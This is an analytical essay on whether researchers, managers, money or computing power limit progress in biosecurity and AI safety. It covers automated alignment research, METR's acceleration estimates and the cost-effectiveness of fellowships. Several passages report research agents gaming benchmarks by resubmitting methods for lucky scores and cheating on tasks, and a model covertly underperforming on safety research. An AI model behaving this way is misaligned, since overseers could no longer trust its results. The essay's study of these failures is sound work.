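In 2022, Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought executive talent "might be the biggest constraint" on the projects they listed, because other people and money achieve little without someone to direct them. They also thought a lack of biological expertise wasn't the bottleneck for many of the best projects, and advised technically minded newcomers to consider other kinds of engineering.

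Snyder-Beattie's later appeals fit this view. In 2025 he wanted a chief executive for the respirator project and people to lead work on two ideas for protecting buildings: filling indoor air with glycols, the germ-killing chemicals in theatrical fog, and improvising air filters from household materials. Nobody was working full-time on the supply of glycols or on the filters. When he offers someone a job and they ask who would do it otherwise, he often has no other candidate. If he is right, those people are barely replaceable.

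These opinions come from one funder at two points in time, so they count as one piece of evidence. Snyder-Beattie also chose a strategy that relies on masks, filters and chemicals, which reduces the need for biologists. The 2022 list excluded medical countermeasures as a general area for large projects, partly because some of that research could have dangerous side effects. A funder who preferred preparing vaccines for every virus family would report a different shortage. In the same interview, Snyder-Beattie agreed that work on medical countermeasures needs specialist knowledge, and said his team had one researcher who had spent only a little time on it.

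He thought fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst biological catastrophes, and a colleague's rough count in 2026 was about 160. Both figures would be far higher if they included the many thousands of other people who work on vaccines and public health.

Abbey argues in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* that biosecurity is probably neglected compared with AI safety at the current margin. Abbey works on training and recruitment at Coefficient Giving, and initially knew of only one organisation doing this work exclusively for biosecurity. Ajeya Cotra, who considers AI a much larger risk, also thinks some generalists should move from AI safety to biosecurity. Emma, the respirator project's interim chief executive in 2025, had trained as a mechanical engineer and briefly run METR. Moves like this help one field but somewhat weaken the other, which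 matters if both are short of managers.

Coefficient Giving wrote in a 2026 job advert that "our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding". The advert was for grantmakers and senior generalists across AI and biosecurity, mostly without deep technical expertise, so it isn't evidence of a shortage of scientists.

Funding may also become the bottleneck if the recruitment succeeds. Coefficient Giving expected its biosecurity team to direct more than $100 million in grants in 2026. Snyder-Beattie has estimated that respirators, protected buildings and early detection could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. At $800 million, that would take eight years of grants at $100 million a year, and in 2025 most of the team's budget was going to prevention instead. The US government's cancelled mRNA projects were worth nearly five years of such grants. New donations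 from AI wealth could fill part of the gap, but for now the team can more easily afford to look for leaders than to fund everything they might build.

### What limits each stage

Between pandemics, researchers are plausibly the bottleneck in basic science and early vaccine design, especially for viruses that few people study. An extra specialist could help produce a prototype vaccine that saves months in a later outbreak. But these specialists need long-term grants, and the NIH found that attracting scientists from other topics is expensive. Hiring more people to design a vaccine after an outbreak has begun would probably achieve very little.

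Trials depend mainly on money and preparation. Funders can pay for more volunteers, overlapping phases and trial sites that are ready before an outbreak. They could pay for large trials of ultraviolet light now. Researchers who can design good trials matter too, but a few of them can direct trials with thousands of volunteers.

Manufacturing capacity limited the supply of vaccines in early 2021, and it probably will again unless somebody pays for spare factories, filling lines and trained staff in advance. For respirators, the bottleneck is the lack of both a committed buyer and someone able to organise production. It isn't obvious which is scarcer, but a large government order would be a good test. If several companies competed to fill it, the order was what had been missing. If nobody credible came forward, the shortage of founders and executives is as serious as Snyder-Beattie believes.

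Regulation and the use of existing tools depend mostly on political decisions. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous, and governments could require all of them to do so. Snyder-Beattie described his team's prevention work, which includes this screening, as "very common-sense things that basically everyone agrees would be good". Governments haven't fully adopted these agreed measures, which is a strong sign that a lack of new knowledge isn't the obstacle, although researchers still have to keep the screening up to date. In 2022 the office supporting the international treaty against biological weapons had four staff, and the treaty had no system for checking whether countries obeyed it.

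Political decisions can also matter more than any product. A commenter on Abbey's post noted that China, New Zealand, Australia, Taiwan and Singapore, which all tried to keep Covid-19 out or eliminate it, had fewer age-adjusted deaths than expected in the first two years of the pandemic. Four of the five are islands, which can close their borders more easily, so other countries might not have done as well. But for much of that time the five had no vaccine and relied on measures that any government could have ordered in January 2020.

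## Allowing for AI that does research

The claim that researchers are the bottleneck depends on funding taking a long time to produce good researchers. AI weakens that premise, because a funder can put hundreds of AI agents to work in an afternoon. But AI does some parts of research much better than others, so the value of another human researcher increasingly depends on which parts people still need to do.

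### Speeding up part of a job

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For example, a researcher might spend 40 hours on each project, 32 of them writing code and running experiments and eight choosing what to test and checking the results. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 3.2 hours and the project takes 11.2, so the researcher works about 3.6 times as fast. The share of time spent choosing and checking rises from 20% to 71%. Even if coding and experiments took no time, those eight hours would remain, so the researcher could work at most five times as fast.

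Choosing and checking are now the bottleneck. Doubling the AI's speed again would raise the gain only from 3.6 to 4.2, while halving the time spent on choosing and checking would raise it to 5.6. An assistant who can only run experiments is worth much less than before. A researcher with good judgement is worth more, because a week of their time now produces 3.6 projects instead of one. Automation can keep making such researchers more valuable until AI takes over choosing and checking too.

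By the same law, designing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine instantly would have made the whole process only 0.6% faster.

People change how they work when one part of the job takes less time. A researcher might run fifty quick experiments instead of thinking hard about one, and gain more than the law predicts. The gain could be smaller if AI's work is harder to check. If checking and choosing took 12 hours instead of 8, the researcher would work only 2.6 times as fast.

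Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa tried several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents had still more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's conclusion assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, which may be wrong now that code takes so little effort to write.

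### Research that a computer can score

Some researchers at AI companies also say that a shortage of researchers is the bottleneck. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says that a lack of human researchers limits progress on alignment because there are far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. The team responded by giving the work to AI agents.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes nine AI agents that tried to find ways to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The paper reports that the agents reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours of research, far above what human researchers had achieved, at a cost of about $18,000.

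A broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested AI agents on fixing ten known faults in small open models, such as deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on a single chip, checked the score and tried again. A method didn't count if it made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

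The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours.

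The comparison favored the agents, which tried about 150 methods for a typical fault and learned from the results, while the human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck. Still, trying so many methods is a real advantage, and it's cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the training runs. Eight hours of a human researcher's time, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, cost $1,200.

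Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and detected no difference. For this sort of work, even experienced people may add little by suggesting methods.

People add more by deciding what to measure. The agents could improve only what the benchmarks scored, and somebody had to build and check those benchmarks. A new or rare fault may have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

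AI agents also do worse when people have already found the easy improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made it 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR let each model spend up to $10,000, but the models made only small further gains. People had needed about 16 hours for each extra 1%, and most of that time went to ideas that failed.

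Money can now buy useful research within days if a good benchmark exists and experiments are quick. Under Todd's definition, researchers can't be the bottleneck for such work, because a donation the size of a researcher's salary buys at least as much progress as another researcher would make. Researchers could still be the bottleneck for building benchmarks, or for research that nobody knows how to score.

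### Choosing and checking

Choosing between research proposals is much harder to score than finding a training method. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a test of this skill, built from 135 proposals for safety experiments that an AI model wrote. Ten safety researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt very confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other.

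The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from luck. None of the other models scored clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the first 77% of the time.

This suggests that people still have an advantage in research taste, though it may be small. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, so on an ordinary pair, one expert's opinion barely helped predict another's. The 77% applies only to the clearest cases. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the AI models couldn't search the web.

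Experts can be wrong too, so a better test than agreement with them would be to carry out a random sample of the proposals and see whether people or AI models had better predicted which would produce something useful. AI agents could do much of the work.

Good judgement matters most when experiments are expensive. Suppose one of two ideas will work, and testing each costs $1 million. Someone who picks the right one first 77% of the time will spend $1.23 million on average to find it, while someone who is right 60% of the time will spend $1.4 million. The better judge saves $170,000. If each test costs $10, the saving is $1.70, and it is easier to try both.

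The need to check results may limit research for longer than the need to choose what to work on. In mathematics, a computer can verify every step of a proof. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an AI system that proved a major conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run, and says a proof checker accepted the proof. He adds that people still have to understand such results. Safety research usually has no such checker to establish that results are correct.

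*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three attempts at automated research at Arcadia Impact, a non-profit. Each run produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled batches of code changes, and researchers who read the records often misunderstood what had happened. The agents sometimes cheated brazenly or pursued a score in ways that missed the point of the task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #194* that OpenAI has found that one of its models covertly underperforms on some safety research.

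*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents that do safety research could mislead people about whether a new system is safe, even if the agents are honest. An overall judgement of safety has to combine many results, and these may share the same mistakes because the agents that produced them had the same training. For example, if ten studies each had a 10% chance of missing a serious fault and their errors were independent, all ten would miss it only once in ten billion cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the agents share a blind spot that hides the fault, the chance that every study misses it is at least 5%, however many studies they do.

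Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also make systematic mistakes. But people from different backgrounds may make different ones. If so, a field that automates most of its research might gain more from a few independent-minded checkers than from many people trained in the same methods.

### How much faster AI companies' research has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on the speed of AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

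METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, a combined index of test scores, had been rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

These figures are uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check how it reached the 80%.

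Research methods can also improve for reasons largely unrelated to AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR agreed that factors other than AI labour had probably mattered in late 2025, but thought AI labour explained most of the speed-up by October 2026.

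Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power for training. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods also takes researchers and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's model, if these two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with no extra computing power takes nine times as much research labour.

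Under less extreme assumptions, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. On this view, Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up no matter how many people it hired.

Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure of about 12, but such reports have been wrong before. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a later experiment, which METR (2026) described in February, returning participants took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The true gain may have been larger, because the experiment lost some of the people and tasks that benefited most. METR also warned that programmers' own estimates of their gains can be quite unreliable.

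Anthropic reported that its Mythos model made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had thought about it. A low-confidence guess in the discussion of the post was that researchers worked about 1.55 times as fast.

If progress in AI doubled, safety research wouldn't necessarily double too. METR measured improvement at well-specified tasks, and much of safety research isn't well specified. If AI speeds up building powerful systems more than it speeds up making them safe, the field has less time to do the same work, and extra safety researchers become more valuable while they can still contribute.

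### Whether computing power becomes the limit

If labour becomes plentiful, computing power for experiments may limit progress instead. How much this matters depends on how easily one can replace the other (their elasticity of substitution).

The table shows how research output changes when labour increases but computing power stays the same, assuming that the two matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
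|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can't double, no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. With an elasticity of 2.58, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output 35-fold, and the company needs little extra computing power. The 2.58 comes from the earlier study of AI companies, which found that labour and computing were strong complements when it counted large experiments instead of all computing power. The higher figure is more relevant if small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. Otherwise, companies have to run large experiments, and extra labour helps much less.

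Past data can't easily settle this, because AI companies were hiring people and buying chips at the same time. The data also come from a period when labour grew much more slowly than it could with AI. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a chip can be used either to supply labour or to run experiments.

Many models assume an answer. Cotra's calculation uses an elasticity of 1. So does a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which assumes that progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power for research to the power 0.45.

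Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses Greenblatt's model to challenge METR's 80%. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, they have four times as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them four times as much computing power. In the model, the extra labour alone would make progress 2.1 times as fast, and adding the computing power would make it four times as fast. In proportional terms, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% would attribute only 44% of the acceleration to AI labour.

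*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. But the elasticity depends on how much computing power for experiments grew, which is separate from computing power for training a finished model. If computing power for experiments hardly grew faster than before while methods improved three times as fast, an elasticity as low as 0.5 is very unlikely. If it quadrupled, even that low elasticity would be consistent with the evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their computing power, which would help outsiders tell which case is closer to the truth.

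Knowing what to pay for next matters more to a funder than dividing the credit. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. But unlike a small non-profit, Anthropic can move chips from other uses into research.

Computing power is already a substantial cost in safety research. Baig and colleagues mention that a project of one or two researchers in Anthropic's fellowship can use $15,000 of it a month. That is $180,000 a year, enough to employ another person. Each attempt in the studies of small models needed only half an hour on one chip. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI agent has been working for days. Testing for that behaviour would need far more computing power and would make people who can choose the right experiments more valuable.

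### If human researchers soon stop mattering

Some people expect AI to take over the judging and checking as well. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, while human researchers are slow and scarce. An AI system that was safe to use and as good as the best human experts at alignment research could do that work much faster.

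If AI systems became able to do this research, the shortage of researchers would be real but temporary. Until then, the most valuable human work might be making sure that people could trust those systems. Afterwards, an extra researcher might add almost nothing.

Forecasts of when this could happen moved much earlier after METR's report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data on AI's role in its research by Benjamin Todd, who did much to spread the talent-gap argument in 2015. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now also treats 2027 as the baseline for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly.

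These forecasts deserve serious attention. Even Greenblatt, a well-informed sceptic of large productivity claims, guessed too low in expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research by July.

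But the trend on the easiest tasks may not continue if the remaining tasks are different. AI improved fastest where a computer could score its work, and its results on *TASTE* were close to guessing. As AI takes over tasks, the remaining ones also become a larger share of the work, as Amdahl's law predicts. Automating all of the work could therefore take much longer than automating most of it, especially if experiments need more chips than companies can get. METR's lowest estimate of 1.1 would mean that progress had hardly accelerated.

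Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to rule out either forecast. Mowshowitz takes the short forecasts very seriously but still advises people to be ready for life to look mostly normal in 2029.

Even if AI did all the research, people would still have to decide whether to act on the results. Suppose it takes a year to find a safeguard and another year to get companies to adopt it. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the whole process takes 1.1 years instead of two, and nearly all of that time is spent on adoption. People who can persuade companies and governments to act could still be scarce after human researchers are no longer useful.

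### Skills that take five years to learn

Someone who begins a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032, so today's shortages are a poor reason to choose it. The decision should depend on what the field will lack then and how likely human researchers are to still matter.

For example, a graduate could start work now and do one unit of useful research a year, or train for five years and then do four units a year. If AI takes over the work after two years, starting now yields two units and training yields nothing. If AI takes over after 15 years, starting now yields 15 units and training yields 40. The two choices yield the same amount if AI takes over after about 6.7 years.

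A graduate who thinks automation is equally likely to come in two years or in 15 would expect 8.5 units from starting now and 20 from training. Long training can still be the better choice when early automation is likely, because late automation would leave many more years to use the skill.

However, work done in the next two years may be worth more if dangerous AI arrives that soon, since there would be few people and little time to deal with it. In this example, starting now is better if a year's work is more than 12.5 times as valuable when automation comes early. People who believe the danger is close could reasonably think it is that valuable. The calculation also assumes that the graduate learns nothing on the job, which exaggerates the advantage of formal training.

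The choice of skill can matter as much as the forecast. If AI takes over routine experiments as soon as the organisations MATS interviewed expect, a graduate who spends five years learning to run them might then produce only half a unit a year instead of four. Even with 15 years before full automation, the graduate would produce five units in total, a third of what they could have produced by starting immediately.

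Research taste and the ability to check AI's work look like safer skills to learn in late 2026, but AI could catch up in those too. Signs of this would include AI models matching experts on repeated tests like *TASTE*, or picking experiments that later turn out well. If that happens, a graduate partway through a long course may do better to leave early and use the skill while it is still scarce.

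## Choosing a remedy

A remedy for one kind of shortage of good researchers may do nothing for another, or even make it worse. For example, training more beginners adds to the problem if the field already has more of them than its senior researchers can supervise.

### What to do about each kind of shortage

If too few people enter a field, the obvious remedies are training and visas. A visa can bring in an experienced researcher within months, but it adds little if that person was already doing the same work in another country. Training takes longer, so the shortage may be over by the time people finish. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019) say in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* that forecasts of shortages of scientists have a dismal record. That is a reason not to train people on the basis of a forecast alone.

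If supervisors are scarce, a funder can pay for research managers or help experienced people learn to supervise. MATS gives each fellow a research manager as well as a mentor, which should leave the mentor more time for scientific advice. In a 2024 MATS alumni survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Mentors with little time or experience were generally less useful. Giving each mentor more fellows could therefore make the programme worse, but fellows can learn from each other without taking up a mentor's time.

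MATS also runs a residency for researchers who can already work independently. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026). The residency will ease the shortage of supervisors only if some residents go on to supervise others. Promoting an excellent researcher to management can also fail, because the field loses their research and may gain a poor manager.

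The remedy for poor matching is better information about candidates. Some organisations told MATS that they would like four-week work trials, which could assess four to five times as many people as longer fellowships but would produce less research. They also wanted mentors to rate every fellow on the same qualities, such as research taste, speed and independence. These ratings would be useless if mentors rated everyone highly, so programmes should check whether the fellows each mentor rated highly later did well.

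Organisations could also refer good candidates they had to reject to other employers. This works best if the next employer makes its own judgement. If two employers each miss 20% of good candidates and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 4%. But good candidates whom the first employer missed gain nothing from a second application if the next employer relies on the first one's judgement. Better matching also has a limited effect when there are few unfilled posts, because it mostly changes who gets them.

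Higher pay is the natural remedy when good candidates turn down jobs for better-paid ones. It becomes expensive if existing staff need raises too, and 80,000 Hours warns that it can attract people for the wrong reasons. It may also have little effect on people who are already keen. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part for no stipend. But the survey left out anyone who skipped MATS because they couldn't afford to live on the stipend, so it can't show how many more people a higher one would attract.

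If a field has too few organisations, funders can search for founders. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and people who build up the field. A founder search can fail by taking managers from organisations that need them, or by creating a group that largely duplicates an existing one. A funder can more easily judge whether a search is needed when it has a particular project in mind, such as a public scorecard of AI companies. It can announce that money is available and see whether anyone credible comes forward.

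Finally, something other than a shortage of people may limit progress. The money should then go to whatever is missing, such as computing power, a stockpile of masks or a campaign for a law, though somebody still has to manage the purchase or run the campaign.

### What is known about training programmes

Of the MATS alumni who graduated before 2025, 80% work on AI safety or security, and 10% co-founded start-ups in the field that are still active. These figures don't show how much difference the programme made, because MATS chooses a small share of its applicants, partly for their ability and interest in AI safety. If 70% of these alumni would be working in the field anyway, the programme increased the share by only ten percentage points.

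In the 2024 survey of alumni from the first four programmes, 49% of the 72 respondents had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the share of all alumni doing such work could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. MATS said it was also looking up where each person worked, which is a better method because it doesn't depend on who replies.

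People can also work in the field without having a job in it. A later MATS review covered people who had extended their stay after the main programme. Within five months of leaving, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. But 33% were doing independent research, only 6% were at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found employment. Five months is a short time to find work, and some of the independent researchers may have preferred to work that way. Still, a funder who wants to know whether the field can absorb more people should ask how many alumni have a post and a supervisor.

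In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" could mean only a small chance, and the most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. The testimony is stronger for a few large successes. Ryan Kidd of MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". One such organisation could be worth more than the research of dozens of other alumni, and an average across alumni would obscure its value.

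Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* shows how large the gap can be between the number of alumni who work in a field and the number who do so because of a programme. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams for a research project. Of 24 people who answered a survey, 71% worked on AI safety or had side projects in it. Arb Research then checked the publications of 101 participants in three online camps. Excluding work from the camp itself, 21 had published on AI for the first time after the camp. Eight of those 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, and had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

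Arb Research concluded that the camp turned 5–10% of participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, probably for $12,000 to $30,000 each. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb Research's directors were former participants. The estimate could be too high because some of the eight might have changed careers anyway, and one publication is a low standard for counting someone as a researcher. It also doesn't apply to MATS, which is more selective and offers much more supervision.

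Neither programme has published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Medicine has a better study. During the Vietnam War, young American doctors could meet their military obligations with two or three years of research at the NIH. Many with little interest in research applied to avoid going to war. Azoulay and colleagues studied 3,075 applicants who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, and compared those who attended with similar applicants the NIH didn't select.

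Those who attended the programme were twice as likely to take a research post afterwards. Anthony Fauci, who later led the NIH's infectious disease institute, said that without it he would probably have been practising medicine in New York. This is good evidence that a short period of research can change a career. But the trainees spent years at one of the world's best medical research centres, while a typical AI safety fellowship lasts about three months.

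### A study that would measure the effect

A fellowship could estimate its effect by comparing applicants just above its admission cutoff with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design. The two groups should be nearly identical except that one got in.

Suppose a programme scores every applicant and admits the top 100. Three years later, 24 of the 30 people who narrowly got in are working on AI safety, compared with 18 of the 30 who narrowly missed out. The programme seems to have raised the share by 20 percentage points, from 60% to 80%, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. Ten cohorts with the same results would provide 300 people in each group and reduce the margin of error to about seven points either way.

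The method works only if scores decide who gets in. But Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) found in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* that NIH staff departed from the ranking in about one in eight decisions on postdoctoral fellowships, often because a project suited an institute's priorities. If staff also favour people they expect to do well, those who get in will differ from rejected applicants with the same scores.

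Heggeness and colleagues instead matched applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. Before matching, 26.6% of fellows in their sample later won an NIH research grant, compared with 16.5% of the other applicants, a gap of ten points. After matching, the estimated effect was 4.0 to 6.3 points. Differences between the applicants therefore probably explain about half of the original gap, even though the sample already left out those with the worst scores.

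A programme that lets mentors choose their own fellows may have no common admission line, but a lottery would solve this problem. Each mentor could name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and the programme would pick one at random. The programme would lose very little, since it would have to reject one of them anyway.

The study would have to follow everyone, including people who left the field. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 young scientists who had narrowly won an NIH grant with 623 who had narrowly missed one. It estimated that a near miss gave a scientist a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH's records of applicants and grant holders. Yet among those who remained, the scientists who had missed out were more likely to write highly cited papers. A study of only the people still in AI safety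 could likewise make rejection seem good for them.

Rejection may itself drive some people away, in which case the difference between the two groups would combine the benefit of getting in with the harm of being turned down. The programme could reduce this problem by telling people who lost the lottery that a mentor had wanted them.

Such a study would measure the programme's effect on borderline applicants, which a funder needs to know before paying for more places. It might understate the value of the whole programme if the strongest fellows gain most. It also wouldn't show whether fellows had displaced other people from jobs, so the programme should ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

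### A funder's choice

A funder wants more technical safety research and could pay for a fellowship, a research manager or a pay rise. Apart from the cost of a fellow, all the numbers in this example are invented.

Kidd says that each additional MATS fellow costs $40,800, so 50 would cost $2.04 million. Suppose the fellowship raises the share of fellows who enter the field by 20 percentage points, which adds ten people, and each stays for four years. That makes 40 researcher-years, at a training cost of $51,000 each. Adding an annual salary of $150,000 brings the full cost to $201,000 per added researcher-year. A funder who credited the fellowship with bringing 80% of its fellows into the field would put the training cost at less than $13,000 per researcher-year.

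A research manager costs $250,000 a year and can supervise four junior researchers who would otherwise have no useful work. Their salaries total $600,000, so the full cost is $850,000, or $212,500 per added researcher-year.

A group of organisations employs 40 researchers at $150,000 each. A 10% pay rise attracts five experienced people who need no supervision. The raises for existing staff cost $600,000 a year and the five new salaries cost $825,000, so each added researcher-year costs $285,000.

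The best choice depends on what the field already has:

| Cost per added researcher-year | Supervisors have time, but few trained people are available | Supervisors are busy, and trained people are waiting | Supervisors are busy, and few trained people are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | $201,000 | Adds nobody | Adds nobody |
| Research manager | Adds nobody | $212,500 | Adds nobody |
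| Fellowship and research manager | $263,500 | $263,500 | $263,500 |
| Pay rise | $285,000 | $285,000 | $285,000 |

The fellowship is the cheapest option in the first case but useless on its own in the other two, because nobody can supervise its graduates. In the last case, it works well when combined with the manager, who would also achieve nothing alone. The pay rise is never the cheapest, but it works in all three cases. It could easily be the best option if an experienced researcher does twice as much useful work as a junior one.

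The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If two of the five experienced recruits come from other safety organisations that can't replace them, the pay rise adds only three people to the field, and each costs the funder $475,000. The fellowship costs more than the pay rise if its effect is below about 7.6 points, even with plenty of supervision. If AI takes over the work after two years instead of four, the fellowship's full cost rises to $252,000. The funder has to pay for training at the start, but it can stop paying for a manager or a higher salary once that spending is no longer useful.

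Who pays the salaries also matters. Arb Research points out that if a government or company employs a programme's graduates, the funder gets their later work for free. In the example, the fellowship would then cost the funder only $51,000 per researcher-year. But a company might have hired someone equally good anyway, in which case the fellowship added very little.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* makes a similar comparison for real programmes, with paying a scientist or doctoral student as the baseline. Its tentative results favoured student groups and research stipends for undergraduates. Such models are most useful for identifying which assumption matters most. Here, the key assumption is whether anyone has time to supervise, which the funder could check with a few phone calls before spending $2 million.

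### An individual's choice

A person deciding whether to take a job needs to know what would happen if they didn't. In another invented example, a graduate would do research worth 100 units a year in a post. If the next-best candidate would do 85 units and need as much supervision, the graduate adds 15 units a year by taking the post.

If the post would otherwise stay empty, there is no other candidate's research to subtract. But supervising the graduate reduces a senior colleague's own work by 30 units, so the graduate adds a net 70. The same person in the same job can therefore add nearly five times as much when the post would otherwise stay empty as when someone else would have filled it.

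The result can depend on what the next-best candidate does instead. If that person would do 40 units of safety research in another post that nobody else would fill, the graduate who takes the first post adds 55 units instead of 15. Most applicants can't know what that person would do, but they can ask the employer whether it would hire its second choice. Leaders in the Rethink Priorities survey thought a second choice would provide about two thirds of the first choice's value. On that estimate, a typical recruit who does 100 units of work would add about 33.

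The graduate could instead take a better-paid job and donate $40,000 a year. If $200,000 given to a good organisation produces 100 units, the donations produce 20 units a year. That is better than taking the post with a strong runner-up but much worse than taking the one that would otherwise stay empty.

80,000 Hours says that a typical application process accepts 1–10% of applicants. Such low odds don't rule out applying, because a graduate who is rejected can still donate. If the chance of being hired is 5%, applying for the post that would stay empty offers a 5% chance of gaining 50 units a year, the difference between 70 from taking the post and 20 from donating, and may take only a few days.

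The chance of success matters much more if the graduate first has to retrain. Suppose the graduate retrains for a year, donating nothing, and then spends five years working in the post or, if they don't get it, donating. Retraining yields an average of 175 units if the chance of getting the post is 30%, but only 112.5 if it is 5%. Donating for all six years yields 120, so retraining is worthwhile if the chance is above 8%.

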